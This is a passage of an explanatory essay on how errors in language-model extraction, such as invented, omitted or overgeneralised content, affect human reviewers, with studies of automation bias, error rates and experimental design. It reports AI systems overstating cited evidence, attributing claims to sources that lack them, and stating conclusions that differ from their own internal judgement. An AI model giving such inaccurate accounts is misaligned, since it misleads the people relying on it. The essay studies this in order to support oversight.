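# How errors in automated extraction affect human judgement of claims

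## From source document to judgement

Automated extraction uses software to pull information from documents so that people need not read them in full. The software is now usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. Its output may be a summary, a table entry or a quotation. Any such output is an *extraction*, and the person who checks it or uses it to judge a claim is the *reviewer*.

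Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment on how people check this kind of output, mention its use in systematic reviews of research, in work with health records and in sorting evidence for lawsuits. They also point to policies that make users responsible for the output's accuracy. The usual safeguard against a wrong extraction is therefore a person who is expected to notice it. Researchers first studied whether people notice such errors, and how their judgement suffers when they don't, in aircraft cockpits, well before language models existed.

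### One date in 55 pages

A debt buyer is a company that buys unpaid debts and then sues the debtors. Most debtors never respond, and the company can then ask the court for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a contest. The court still has to check that the request meets the law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built for this work with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Case files there average about 55 pages, and the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes per case verifying more than a dozen requirements. One requirement is that the company sue within four years of the debtor's last payment, so a whole claim can fail because of one date.

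The source document in this case is a bundle containing the complaint (the company's statement of its claim), the request for judgment and often one or more sworn declarations with business records. The company suing for the money assembled it, so it can contain errors before any software processes it.

The tool then starts the extraction by converting the pages, some of them scans, into machine-readable text. A search step picks out the four or ten pages that look most relevant to the legal question, and a language model copies the relevant quotes and tables from them. The program looks for each quote in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes a short answer from what remains. The conversion can garble a digit, the search can miss the page that matters, and the model can pick the wrong date from a page with many dates. Looking up each quote protects against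 invented quotations, but not against genuine ones that don't settle the question.

The reviewer's screen shows much less than the whole file. In the example Worledge and colleagues give, it shows a recommendation ("Satisfied"), a sentence explaining that the plaintiff alleges a last payment on 12/04/2022, and a quotation from page 2 of the complaint giving the date as December 4, 2022. A link opens the original page with the passage highlighted. The other pages are available, but the reviewer has to choose to open them.

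The reviewer then makes a judgement, marking the requirement on this screen as satisfied or not. The decision comes last, when a judge grants or refuses the request. By then, several people may have handled the date, and the result can be money taken out of someone's wages.

### Does it match, and is it true?

A reviewer may face two different questions about that date. One is whether the extraction matches its source, which I'll call a *faithfulness check*. Irons and colleagues call this "veracity assessment" and treat fact-checking as a related but separate field. Participants in their experiment checked details that a language model had extracted from science news articles. In an article about the capercaillie, a large woodland grouse, they had to check where the study took place. The correct answer was Scotland, and the altered version gave Alberta, Canada. Participants could check this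 by reading the article, without knowing anything about grouse.

The other question is whether the claim is true or the decision right. In the debt case, it is whether the company sued in time. According to Worledge and colleagues, California requires the company to allege a date of last payment in its complaint, support that date with evidence in a sworn declaration, and file within four years of the supported date. Even a perfect quotation from the complaint shows only that the company alleged a date.

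Suppose the company filed its complaint in March 2024, and the complaint gives 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment. The software quotes that sentence exactly. But the account records attached to the declaration, thirty pages later, show that the last payment came in June 2019, so the claim is about nine months too late. A reviewer who compares the quotation with page 2 will correctly find that it matches, and will approve a claim that the court should reject.

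Did the software make a mistake here? That depends on its task. If the task was to report the date the company alleges, the quotation is complete. If the task was to establish when the last payment took place, the software left out the record that mattered, and the extraction contains an *omission*. The same sentence on the same screen can be a good extraction for one purpose and a bad one for another. (And if the company's records were themselves false, even a flawless extraction of the whole file would not reveal it.)

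A reviewer can also reach the right decision from a faulty extraction. If the software reads 12/04/2022 as 12 April when the source means 4 December, the screen shows a *false statement*, something the source does not say, and the extraction fails a faithfulness check. But a March 2024 filing falls within four years of either date, so if the records support the December date, a reviewer who trusts the screen makes the right decision on the wrong evidence. If the complaint and the records had both given December 2019 and the screen had shown 2022, the error would have changed the outcome, and a quick look at page 2 would have exposed it.

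How much an extraction error affects a judgement depends partly on how close the extracted fact is to the threshold that decides the case. An experiment on faithfulness checks does not directly measure the accuracy of decisions, because people who are good at spotting mismatches that don't affect the decision may still fail to notice that a matching quotation is irrelevant.

### Words for the ways it goes right and wrong

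This section uses *error share* to mean the fraction of extracted items that are wrong, which makes the experiments easier to compare. If software extracts one date from each of 100 debt files and gets ten of the dates wrong, the error share is 10%.

The reviewer now judges all 100 files. On the ten with a wrong date, the reviewer's final judgement is right six times, a *catch rate* of 60%. On the ninety with a right date, it is right 81 times, a *correct-acceptance rate* of 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show that when most extractions are right, doubting a small share of them can cause more wrong judgements than trusting a large share of the wrong ones. Of the reviewer's thirteen wrong judgements, nine are on files where the software made no mistake.

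Neither rate means much alone. In a pure faithfulness check, a reviewer can get a perfect correct-acceptance rate by approving everything, or a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. The name "catch rate" is also slightly misleading when reviewers are scored on their final decision, because any right judgement on a wrong extraction counts as a catch. A reviewer who never noticed that 12 April should have been 4 December still gets credit if their final judgement is right.

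*Over-reliance* is following a wrong extraction when the reviewer would have judged correctly without it. If the decisive record is on page 41 and a reviewer with four minutes would never have reached it, the wrong extraction has not made the judgement worse, and following it does not count as over-reliance. An experimenter therefore needs some idea of how people judge unaided, so Worledge and colleagues counted the cases in which assisted reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation and unassisted ones had judged correctly. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring a correct extraction and judging wrongly as a result.

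Both terms describe what people do, whereas trust is what they believe about the system. Irons and colleagues rightly distinguish the two, since a reviewer can express doubts about a tool and still accept nearly everything it produces. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, underlies much over-reliance. To observe it, experimenters have to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant mistakes, called *seeded errors*.

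### From cockpit aids to language models

The term automation bias comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots using airline-style automation in simulated flights and defined the bias as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, in this case is to rely on the machine's message instead of checking the instruments.

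*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how such a shortcut can help and harm the same person. Eighty students worked through simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

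The group with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students only 0.18. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the aided students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They did this even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

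Researchers in this tradition call a student's failure to respond to an event that the automated aid didn't announce an "omission error", and following a wrong instruction from the aid a "commission error". For extraction, "omission" is more useful as a term for what the software leaves out, whether or not the reviewer notices. The two uses are related because an aid that gives no alert and a summary that lacks a crucial record both leave the person with no prompt to check.

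Related work on alarms covers the same two situations: how operators act when a warning sounds, and how they act when it doesn't. Other work studied complacency, or slack monitoring of a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that tried to unify complacency and automation bias in one theory, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An attorney with a dozen requirements to get through in four minutes faces similar pressure on attention.

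The next large body of work came from medicine. In breast screening, computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) investigated how incorrect output affected the reliability of users' decisions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both the benefit and the harm of software that warns prescribers about dangerous prescriptions. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When the software gave no alert, participants also missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no software.

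Expertise only partly protects people against automated errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was a simulation and was wrong on 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than software in clinical use, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible but provides little evidence of how often they are misled in a clinic.

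In nearly all of these studies the machine gave advice or an alert, and the evidence itself stayed in front of the person. The gauge was on the screen and the X-ray was on the light box. A language model that restates a document does something different, because its output takes the place of the evidence. The reviewer who sees "4 December 2022" has no competing reading in view. The contradiction, if there is one, sits in pages that the software was supposed to save them from reading. (The Los Angeles tool does both, since it adds a recommendation to the quotation, so a reviewer who goes wrong with it may have followed either.)

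The other obvious difference is that the output is good prose. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, argued that an authoritative style makes false statements harder to detect in medical advice from language models of that time. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias worse, and classes the idea only as plausible. The older aids produced plenty of automation bias with bare alerts and one-line instructions.

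Extraction has an advantage over most advice because a reviewer can compare it with the source. Sánchez contrasts a mark on an X-ray, which a doctor can check quickly by looking at the spot, with a diagnosis written in fluent prose, which takes about as much reasoning to check as to reach independently. He offers this difference as a hypothesis for why AI has helped more with the first kind of task. An extracted date with a link to its page is similar to the mark on the X-ray, since the reviewer can click, read one sentence and see whether it matches. An omission has no page to link to, so to be sure that nothing in the file contradicts the date, the reviewer would have to read the other 54 pages, which would leave little point in having the extraction.

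## What automated extraction gets wrong, and how often

Invented court cases are probably the best-known failure of language models. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York courts' rules for AI, cites a database of more than 2,200 such incidents. Most extraction errors are less dramatic, such as giving the right number for the wrong country or copying a result without the condition attached to it.

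### Kinds of error

Invented content has no basis in any source. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked ChatGPT "Is Türkiye in the EU?", the answer linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". No such article exists, and the EU has no policy of that name. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) reports this example from tests of four AI assistants by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, which compiled the toolkit together.

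Misstated numbers are often real figures applied to the wrong thing. In the same tests, ChatGPT reported seven bird flu cases in the UK and Europe, but seven was the figure for the UK alone. A wrong attribution credits a claim to a source that doesn't contain it. The assistant Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian site 1tv.ge about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to 1tv.ge, he hadn't.

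An answer can match its source and still be false. When asked about NATO, Copilot said the alliance had 30 members and left out Sweden. It accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024, so the answer was wrong.

Overgeneralisation is a subtler error, in which a summary presents what happened to certain people at a certain time as a general truth. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original texts. One original reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. In the ChatGPT-3.5 summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

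That change is mild, but another of their examples could affect a prescription. Researchers had concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses, and had no effect on their body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in these patients. That sentence omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the body mass result, and the conclusion it restates doesn't mention safety. An overgeneralisation is therefore a false statement that usually results from an omission. It's easy to miss because a reviewer who looks up the original sentence will see that it closely resembles the summary.

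An answer can also be correct but incomplete. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, tested two models on studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and adolescents. They graded an answer as partially correct if, for instance, it gave the mean and standard deviation but left out the range, or listed the graft types but missed one.

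Finally, automated extraction can omit contrary evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined a machine-written report that compared two approaches to generating images and judged one more promising. The report cited a paper on a system called Emu3, which found that people preferred Emu3's images to those of a rival, SDXL. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored below SDXL on a standard benchmark, and the report's conclusion did not account for this. A reviewer who followed the citation and stopped at the favourable result would have confirmed the claim.

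### Why omissions are harder to find

In the debt file, ruling out a contradicting record meant reading the other 54 pages. Williams describes the same problem in legal drafting, where a lawyer can check a fabricated citation against the record but can find a missed precedent only by redoing the research.

Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't discharge a lawyer's duty "even in principle". That is too strong for extraction into a fixed form, because a reviewer who sees an empty cell labelled "length of follow-up" at least knows what to search for. A cell that reads "not reported" is harder to check, because it looks the same whether the study lacks the figure or the software missed it. A list with three of the four graft types looks complete. A prose summary has no cells to show the reviewer what is missing.

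Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, classified the errors that three models made on the trials behind a Japanese sepsis treatment guideline. Depending on the model, 73% to 93% of the errors in outcome data, such as numbers of deaths, were missing data, and 4% to 10% were invented data. In background data, such as trial design, missing data made up a smaller share of errors, at 40% to 67%, and incorrect values were more common.

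In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) found much the same with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and Grok-3 on 58 medical trials. The models' output was mostly right (high precision) but consistently left out key information (poor recall). Prompts that named the outcomes wanted for each medical field raised recall by up to 15%, so at least some of the omissions came from vague instructions.

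### Error rates for data fields

Researchers who write a systematic review collect the studies on a question and copy the same items from each into a table. Errors are fairly easy to count because each item has an expected answer.

Vivekanantha and colleagues had two medical students extract 48 fields from each of eight studies. A surgical resident then checked the students' agreed version, which became the answer key. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields, or 82%. Based on sums of the published categories, GPT-5.2 was fully correct on 85.4% of fields and incorrect on 6.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro was fully correct on 84.9% and incorrect on 5.5%. The remaining answers were partially correct. The abstract gives 95.1% as the share of fields on which at least one model was fully correct, but the published breakdown adds up to only 339 fields, or 88.3%, which is the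 safer figure to use.

Both models got the author, year, journal and study design right every time, but were both fully correct on only 69% of the details of the repeat operation.

*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026), a case study from health economics, gives a lower figure. It used a commercial review platform, Nested Knowledge, to repeat a human review of the economic burden of advanced pancreatic cancer. Mean accuracy per study was 72.93%. On average, 13.35% of items were incorrect, 7.92% were missing and 5.28% were incomplete, and the software invented nothing. For costs, a main subject of the review, 25.37% of items were incorrect. The platform's makers have since changed the extraction feature, so these figures describe an earlier version.

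Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, tested a system that the UK Health Security Agency built around an older open model. Their test covered a wider range of study designs, including qualitative and modelling studies, and included some open-ended questions. When asked which outcomes a study monitored, the system was fully accurate for one of 24 studies.

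| Test | Models | Sample | Rated fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oami and colleagues, begun May 2024 | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 504 background and 208 outcome fields, 36 studies | 82–92% of background fields, 28–81% of outcome fields |
| Simmons and colleagues, published November 2025 | LLaMa 3-70B | 173 fields, 24 articles | 42% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues, published April 2026 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 384 fields, 8 studies | 85% for each model |
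| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues, published August 2026 | Nested Knowledge platform | Studies in one review of pancreatic cancer costs | 73% on average |

### Error rates for summaries and reports

Summaries have no fixed list of expected answers, and reported hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries. The lowest rate comes from a test of clinical note generation in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences that models had written under 18 set-ups. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences, or about 190, and an omission rate of 3.45%.

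*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examines GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summaries of 100 hospital visits. The summaries could be accurate, but some included made-up information or left out clinically relevant information. On average, individual errors had a low potential to harm patients.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for wording that widened conclusions in summaries of science. They coded whether each text contained a statement about a whole category of people or things, a result in the present tense or a recommendation for action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these. The number rose to 65 in the summaries ChatGPT-4o produced in March 2025 and to 89 in those from LLaMA 3.3 70B. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 31, much closer to the original 20.

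Most of the models made more errors when the prompt asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 when the prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning the mistake may have made it more likely, but they didn't test this.

They also had a human comparison. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes summaries of medical articles by experts, and these didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. (Odds exaggerate the gap when the outcome is common, so this doesn't mean that five times as many summaries generalised.)

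This method counts changes of wording and doesn't settle whether the broader claim is justified. More than half of the full set of 200 abstracts already generalised before any model processed them. Some of the broader sentences may well be true, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) says a chatbot's broad reading can be appropriate where related research supports it. It also warns that chatbots may state findings more broadly than the scientists who produced them would accept. In a faithfulness check, the difference from the source is an error even if the broader claim is justified.

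Newer systems still overstate conclusions. Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven of them on long research reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another for anything that qualified or contradicted it. An automated judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially misleading. Depending on the set of questions, the share of misleading conclusions was about 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, which did worst. The judge may be stricter than a human reader because it receives evidence from a program instructed to look for problems, so the differences between systems probably deserve more weight than the absolute levels.

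One reason for the overstatement is that the systems don't always open the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of them. But reading more may not be enough. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models could tell that nobody had yet studied 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers. GPT-6-Astra judged this correctly for 98% of the questions when asked directly, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones made better judgements but had larger gaps between what they judged to be true and what their answers said.

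In that experiment, the model got the facts right but introduced the error at the writing stage. Zyskind largely repaired it by asking for the judgement separately, checking each cited paper on its own, and assembling a fixed answer from the results. Plain statements that a question was open then rose from 8% to 95%.

### News answers

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June and July 2025. They didn't know which assistant had produced each answer, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025). EBU (2025), the European Broadcasting Union's own account of the results, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, defined as one that could materially mislead a reader. It also reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies. A BBC study from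 February 2025 had found significant issues in more than half of the answers it checked.

The headline figure of 45% covers more than extraction errors. It includes missing context and opinion presented as fact, and an answer could also fail for accurately citing an unsuitable source. The 20% figure for major inaccuracies is more relevant to a reviewer of extractions, but it still includes cases like the NATO answer, where the assistant correctly relayed an outdated story.

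### Why the rates are hard to compare

The 1.47% figure for clinical notes is a share of sentences, while the 45% figure for news is a share of whole answers, so we can't conclude from them that models are thirty times better at medicine. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, a 40-sentence document would have a 45% chance of containing at least one. The match with the news figure is a coincidence, and the two studies looked for different faults, but a change of unit alone can produce a gap of that size.

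The definition of an error matters nearly as much. Simmons and colleagues rated 42% of their fields as accurate but 68% as acceptable, because they forgave small slips that a human reviewer might also make, such as giving a study's location as "a city in Scotland" instead of Glasgow. Oami and colleagues counted a background field as error-free if it contained about 80% of the information, while Vivekanantha and colleagues required every mean, range and percentage. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from March 2024, got 92% of its background fields right by the looser of these two standards, and GPT-5.2 got 85% of its fields right by the stricter one. Because the standards differ, the lower score is little evidence that models have become worse.

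Results also vary with the prompt and from one run to the next, and a single published percentage can hide much of this variation. When Oami and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to find and correct problems in its own answer, its share of error-free outcome fields rose from 27.8% to 63.0%. ChatGPT-4o's outcome data were consistent across three sessions in only 44.8% of cases.

The answer key used to score a model can also contain errors, because people make it. At least two people had extracted the data that Oami and colleagues used as their standard, and the team still went back to the original papers to correct errors they found in it. If 3% of the fields in a key were wrong and nobody corrected them, a perfect model would score 97%.

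Correcting the key can also inflate the model's measured accuracy. Researchers have a reason to reopen the paper when the model and the key disagree, but not when both contain the same mistake, so the field counts as correct. A grader who knows whose answer it is may also be more lenient or more severe, which blinding would help prevent. The resident who graded the answers of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro knew which answers came from the models, and he had also checked the key.

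An error share of 15% would be easier to interpret alongside the error rate for people doing the same work. These tests of data fields don't measure that rate, because they use human extraction as the standard instead of scoring it. They do show that human judgement is noisy. Two evaluators who checked ChatGPT-4o's outcome data for Oami and colleagues agreed on whether a field contained an error only 75.8% of the time, and a third person had to settle the rest. So the human error rate isn't zero, but claims that a model extracts data "as well as a person" need a test that grades both against the source.

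### From one field to a whole table

Even if each field is rarely wrong, most tables can contain at least one mistake. Suppose each field has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* fields in a table are right is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If 2% of extracted fields are wrong and errors are independent, a table of 40 fields has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of containing at least one error. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is 87%. The average table still has few errors, 0.8 in the first case and two in the second, so a reviewer who spot-checks five fields will usually find nothing wrong.

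GPT-5.2 gave plainly incorrect answers 6.5% of the time, so the formula gives a 96% chance of at least one wrong field across 48 fields. This matches the published breakdown, in which GPT-5.2 got at least one field plainly wrong in each of the eight studies, as did Gemini 3 Pro. In the health-economics review, too, no study had every item extracted correctly.

Whether this matters depends on how the reviewer uses the table. If their claim depends on one field, only the chance of an error in that field matters. A calculation that uses the whole table includes all of its errors, although many will be too small or not relevant enough to the question to change the result.

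The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. A confusing paper or a bad scan can cause errors in many fields at once, and in the knee-surgery test the number of fields that GPT-5.2 got plainly wrong ranged from one to seven per study. When errors cluster, more tables are error-free than the formula predicts, and the others contain more errors. In the extreme case, an error share of 5% could come from one table in twenty with every field wrong.

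## How experiments measure the effect

Reviewers correct some extraction errors, miss others, and reject some correct entries, so the number of wrong fields in a table isn't the same as the number of wrong judgements based on it. To measure how the errors affect judgement, an experimenter has to know which extractions are wrong, how people judge with them, and how people would have judged without them.

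### Planted errors and natural ones

The easiest way to know which extractions are wrong is to introduce errors deliberately. When Irons and colleagues ran a language model on three articles, all 15 of its answers were correct, so there were no errors for participants to detect. The researchers then told the model to give plausible but incorrect answers to the same questions. One of them edited these answers to match the correct ones in format and level of detail, so that participants couldn't identify them by appearance. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong.

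An experimenter who inserts errors deliberately (seeding) knows reliably which answers are wrong and controls how many there are. If every answer has a right and a wrong version, the experimenter can also show the right version to some people and the wrong one to others, so that the effect of an error isn't confused with the difficulty of the item.

Seeded errors may not resemble real ones. The altered answers that Irons and colleagues print as examples are all false statements, such as "Alberta" in place of "Scotland". None simply leaves out part of a true answer, although missing data made up most of the errors that Oami and colleagues found in outcome fields. A high catch rate for seeded false statements is not evidence that reviewers would catch omissions.

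Experiments can instead use errors that a model made on its own. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had people check the truth of 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini model had given to users. These errors have a realistic mix and frequency, but someone has to find them first, and subtle errors are the most likely to be missed and marked correct in the answer key. Natural errors can also be scarce. If 2% of extractions are wrong, the experimenter needs 1,000 items to get 20 errors.

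### Why the study needs an unaided baseline

Suppose software has extracted the wrong date from 100 debt files, and reviewers who see those dates judge 60 of the claims correctly. Whether the wrong dates misled them on the other 40 depends on how they would have done with the file alone. If unaided reviewers judge 90 of the same 100 claims correctly, the wrong dates led to 30 fewer correct judgements. If unaided reviewers also get 60 right, the wrong dates made no net difference, and the 40 errors most likely occurred because the files are hard to judge.

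A study in which everyone sees the extraction can measure the catch rate but not over-reliance, because a low catch rate can occur with a lot of over-reliance or with none.

Irons and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the whole article, three relevant paragraphs or a model's explanation beside each extracted answer, so the differences between groups are good evidence about those three kinds of support. But no group had to find information, such as the location of the capercaillie study, without an extracted answer, so the results can't show whether the extraction itself helped or harmed.

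Experiments can establish a baseline by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without the extraction. People who choose to use a tool may be less experienced or more trusting than those who don't, and random assignment evens out such differences if the groups are large enough. Both groups should judge the same items. Documents that the software gets wrong may well be harder for people too, so unaided accuracy across all documents would be too high a baseline for them.

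Comparing aided with unaided reviewers shows only the net effect of an extraction error. If 40% of reviewers given a wrong date misjudge a file, compared with 30% of unaided reviewers, the date may have misled 10% and helped nobody, or misled 25% and helped 15%. A wrong date can help by leading a reviewer to the right page.

An experimenter can see who changed their mind by asking each person for a judgement before and after they see a program's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 200 people read hotel reviews and decide whether each was genuine or fake. After each decision, participants saw a program's verdict and could revise their own. Most research on the subject now works this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them asked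 participants for a judgement before showing them the advice.

When this two-step design is used to study extraction, the reviewer has to read the document to make a first judgement, which is the work the extraction was supposed to save. The first judgement can also change the second. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. The design may therefore understate over-reliance in offices where reviewers see the extraction first.

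A third option is to have each person judge the same cases twice, with and without the software, with enough time in between to forget them. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers did this with 60 examinations. Of the cancers the software had missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the software. Because each reader is compared with themselves, even ten people can reveal a difference, though they are too few to estimate its size precisely.

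### Studies inside ongoing work

An organisation can also run the comparison on its real caseload by randomly assigning cases to staff with or without the software. Errors then occur at their natural rate, the reviewers are the people who do the job, and their decisions have consequences.

The Swedish MASAI trial, also covered by Sánchez, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in a breast-screening programme to either AI-supported reading of their mammograms or the standard reading by two people. The hard part of such a trial is finding out which readings were right. Here the researchers could wait and count the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

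A court or a review team usually can't check a judgement against a later event, so it needs adjudicators to study the full source and decide what the right judgement was. The adjudicators should be blinded, meaning they don't know which judgements came from aided reviewers. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, and blinded experts scored their reasoning.

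In extraction experiments, adjudicators should also reach their verdict without seeing the machine's output, since a wrongly extracted date could mislead them as easily as it misled the reviewer. They need to examine files on which aided and unaided reviewers agree, too, because both groups can make the same mistake.

### Two reviewers with the same score

Given an answer key, an experimenter can calculate the accuracy of the final judgements from the error share *e*, the correct-acceptance rate *k* and the catch rate *c*:

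final accuracy = (1 − *e*)*k* + *ec*

The first term is the share of all items that the software got right and the reviewer judged correctly. The second is the share that the software got wrong but the reviewer judged correctly.

Take an invented faithfulness check with 1,000 extracted items, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewer A accepts 846 of the 900 right items and rejects 54 of the 100 wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 891 of the right items and rejects only 9 of the wrong ones. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90 for A and 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90 for B. (Someone who accepted all 1,000 items without reading them would also score 90%.)

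| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-acceptance rate (*k*) | 94% | 99% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 54% | 9% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Items accepted | 892 | 982 |
| Errors among accepted items | 46 (5.2%) | 91 (9.3%) |
| Sensitivity | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Response bias | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The two reviews have very different consequences for anyone who uses the accepted items. Review A cut the share of errors among those items from 10% to about 5%, but it also rejected 54 correct items. Review B rejected only 9 correct items but left the share of errors almost unchanged.

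Overall accuracy can hide a large fall in *c* because right items outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so a one-point gain in *k* offsets a nine-point loss in *c*. Experimenters therefore need to report the two rates separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

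The last two rows of the table come from signal-detection theory, a method for analysing tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. The theory assumes that each item arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong items arouse more suspicion on average, but some wrong items look fine and some right ones look odd.

*Sensitivity* is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong items arouse and the average for right items. A reviewer who can't tell them apart has a sensitivity of zero. *Response bias* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a positive value means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong items, both measures follow from the two rates:

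sensitivity = z(*k*) + z(*c*)

response bias = [z(*k*) − z(*c*)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 94% becomes 1.555 and 9% becomes −1.341. Reviewer A's sensitivity is 1.555 + 0.100, or about 1.7, and B's is 2.326 − 1.341, or about 1.0. Their response biases are about 0.7 and 1.8.

Both reviewers lean towards accepting items, B much more strongly, but B is also worse at telling right items from wrong ones. Telling B to be more suspicious may move the threshold, but that alone won't improve B's ability to tell the items apart. With B's current ability, catching 54 errors, as A does, would mean rejecting about 170 right items, three times as many as A rejects. To improve, B would need something that makes errors easier to recognise, such as more time or better access to the source.

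### Acceptance, time and changes of mind

The *acceptance rate* is the share of extractions that a reviewer accepts, which is 89.2% for A and 98.2% for B. An organisation can record it without knowing which extractions are right, which makes it cheap, but it is a poor guide to quality when used alone. Irons and colleagues treated 70% as the appropriate level in their experiment, because 70% of the answers were right. Someone who accepted 70% of the answers at random would meet that standard and still be right only 58% of the time. (For this reason, they also reported accuracy on the wrong answers separately.)

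Automated extraction is supposed to save time, so experiments measure *time per item*. The average depends heavily on which items are included. Irons and colleagues averaged the times for correct judgements only, so if a participant accepted a wrong answer after two seconds, that time was left out.

For numerical judgements, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance they could have moved:

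weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

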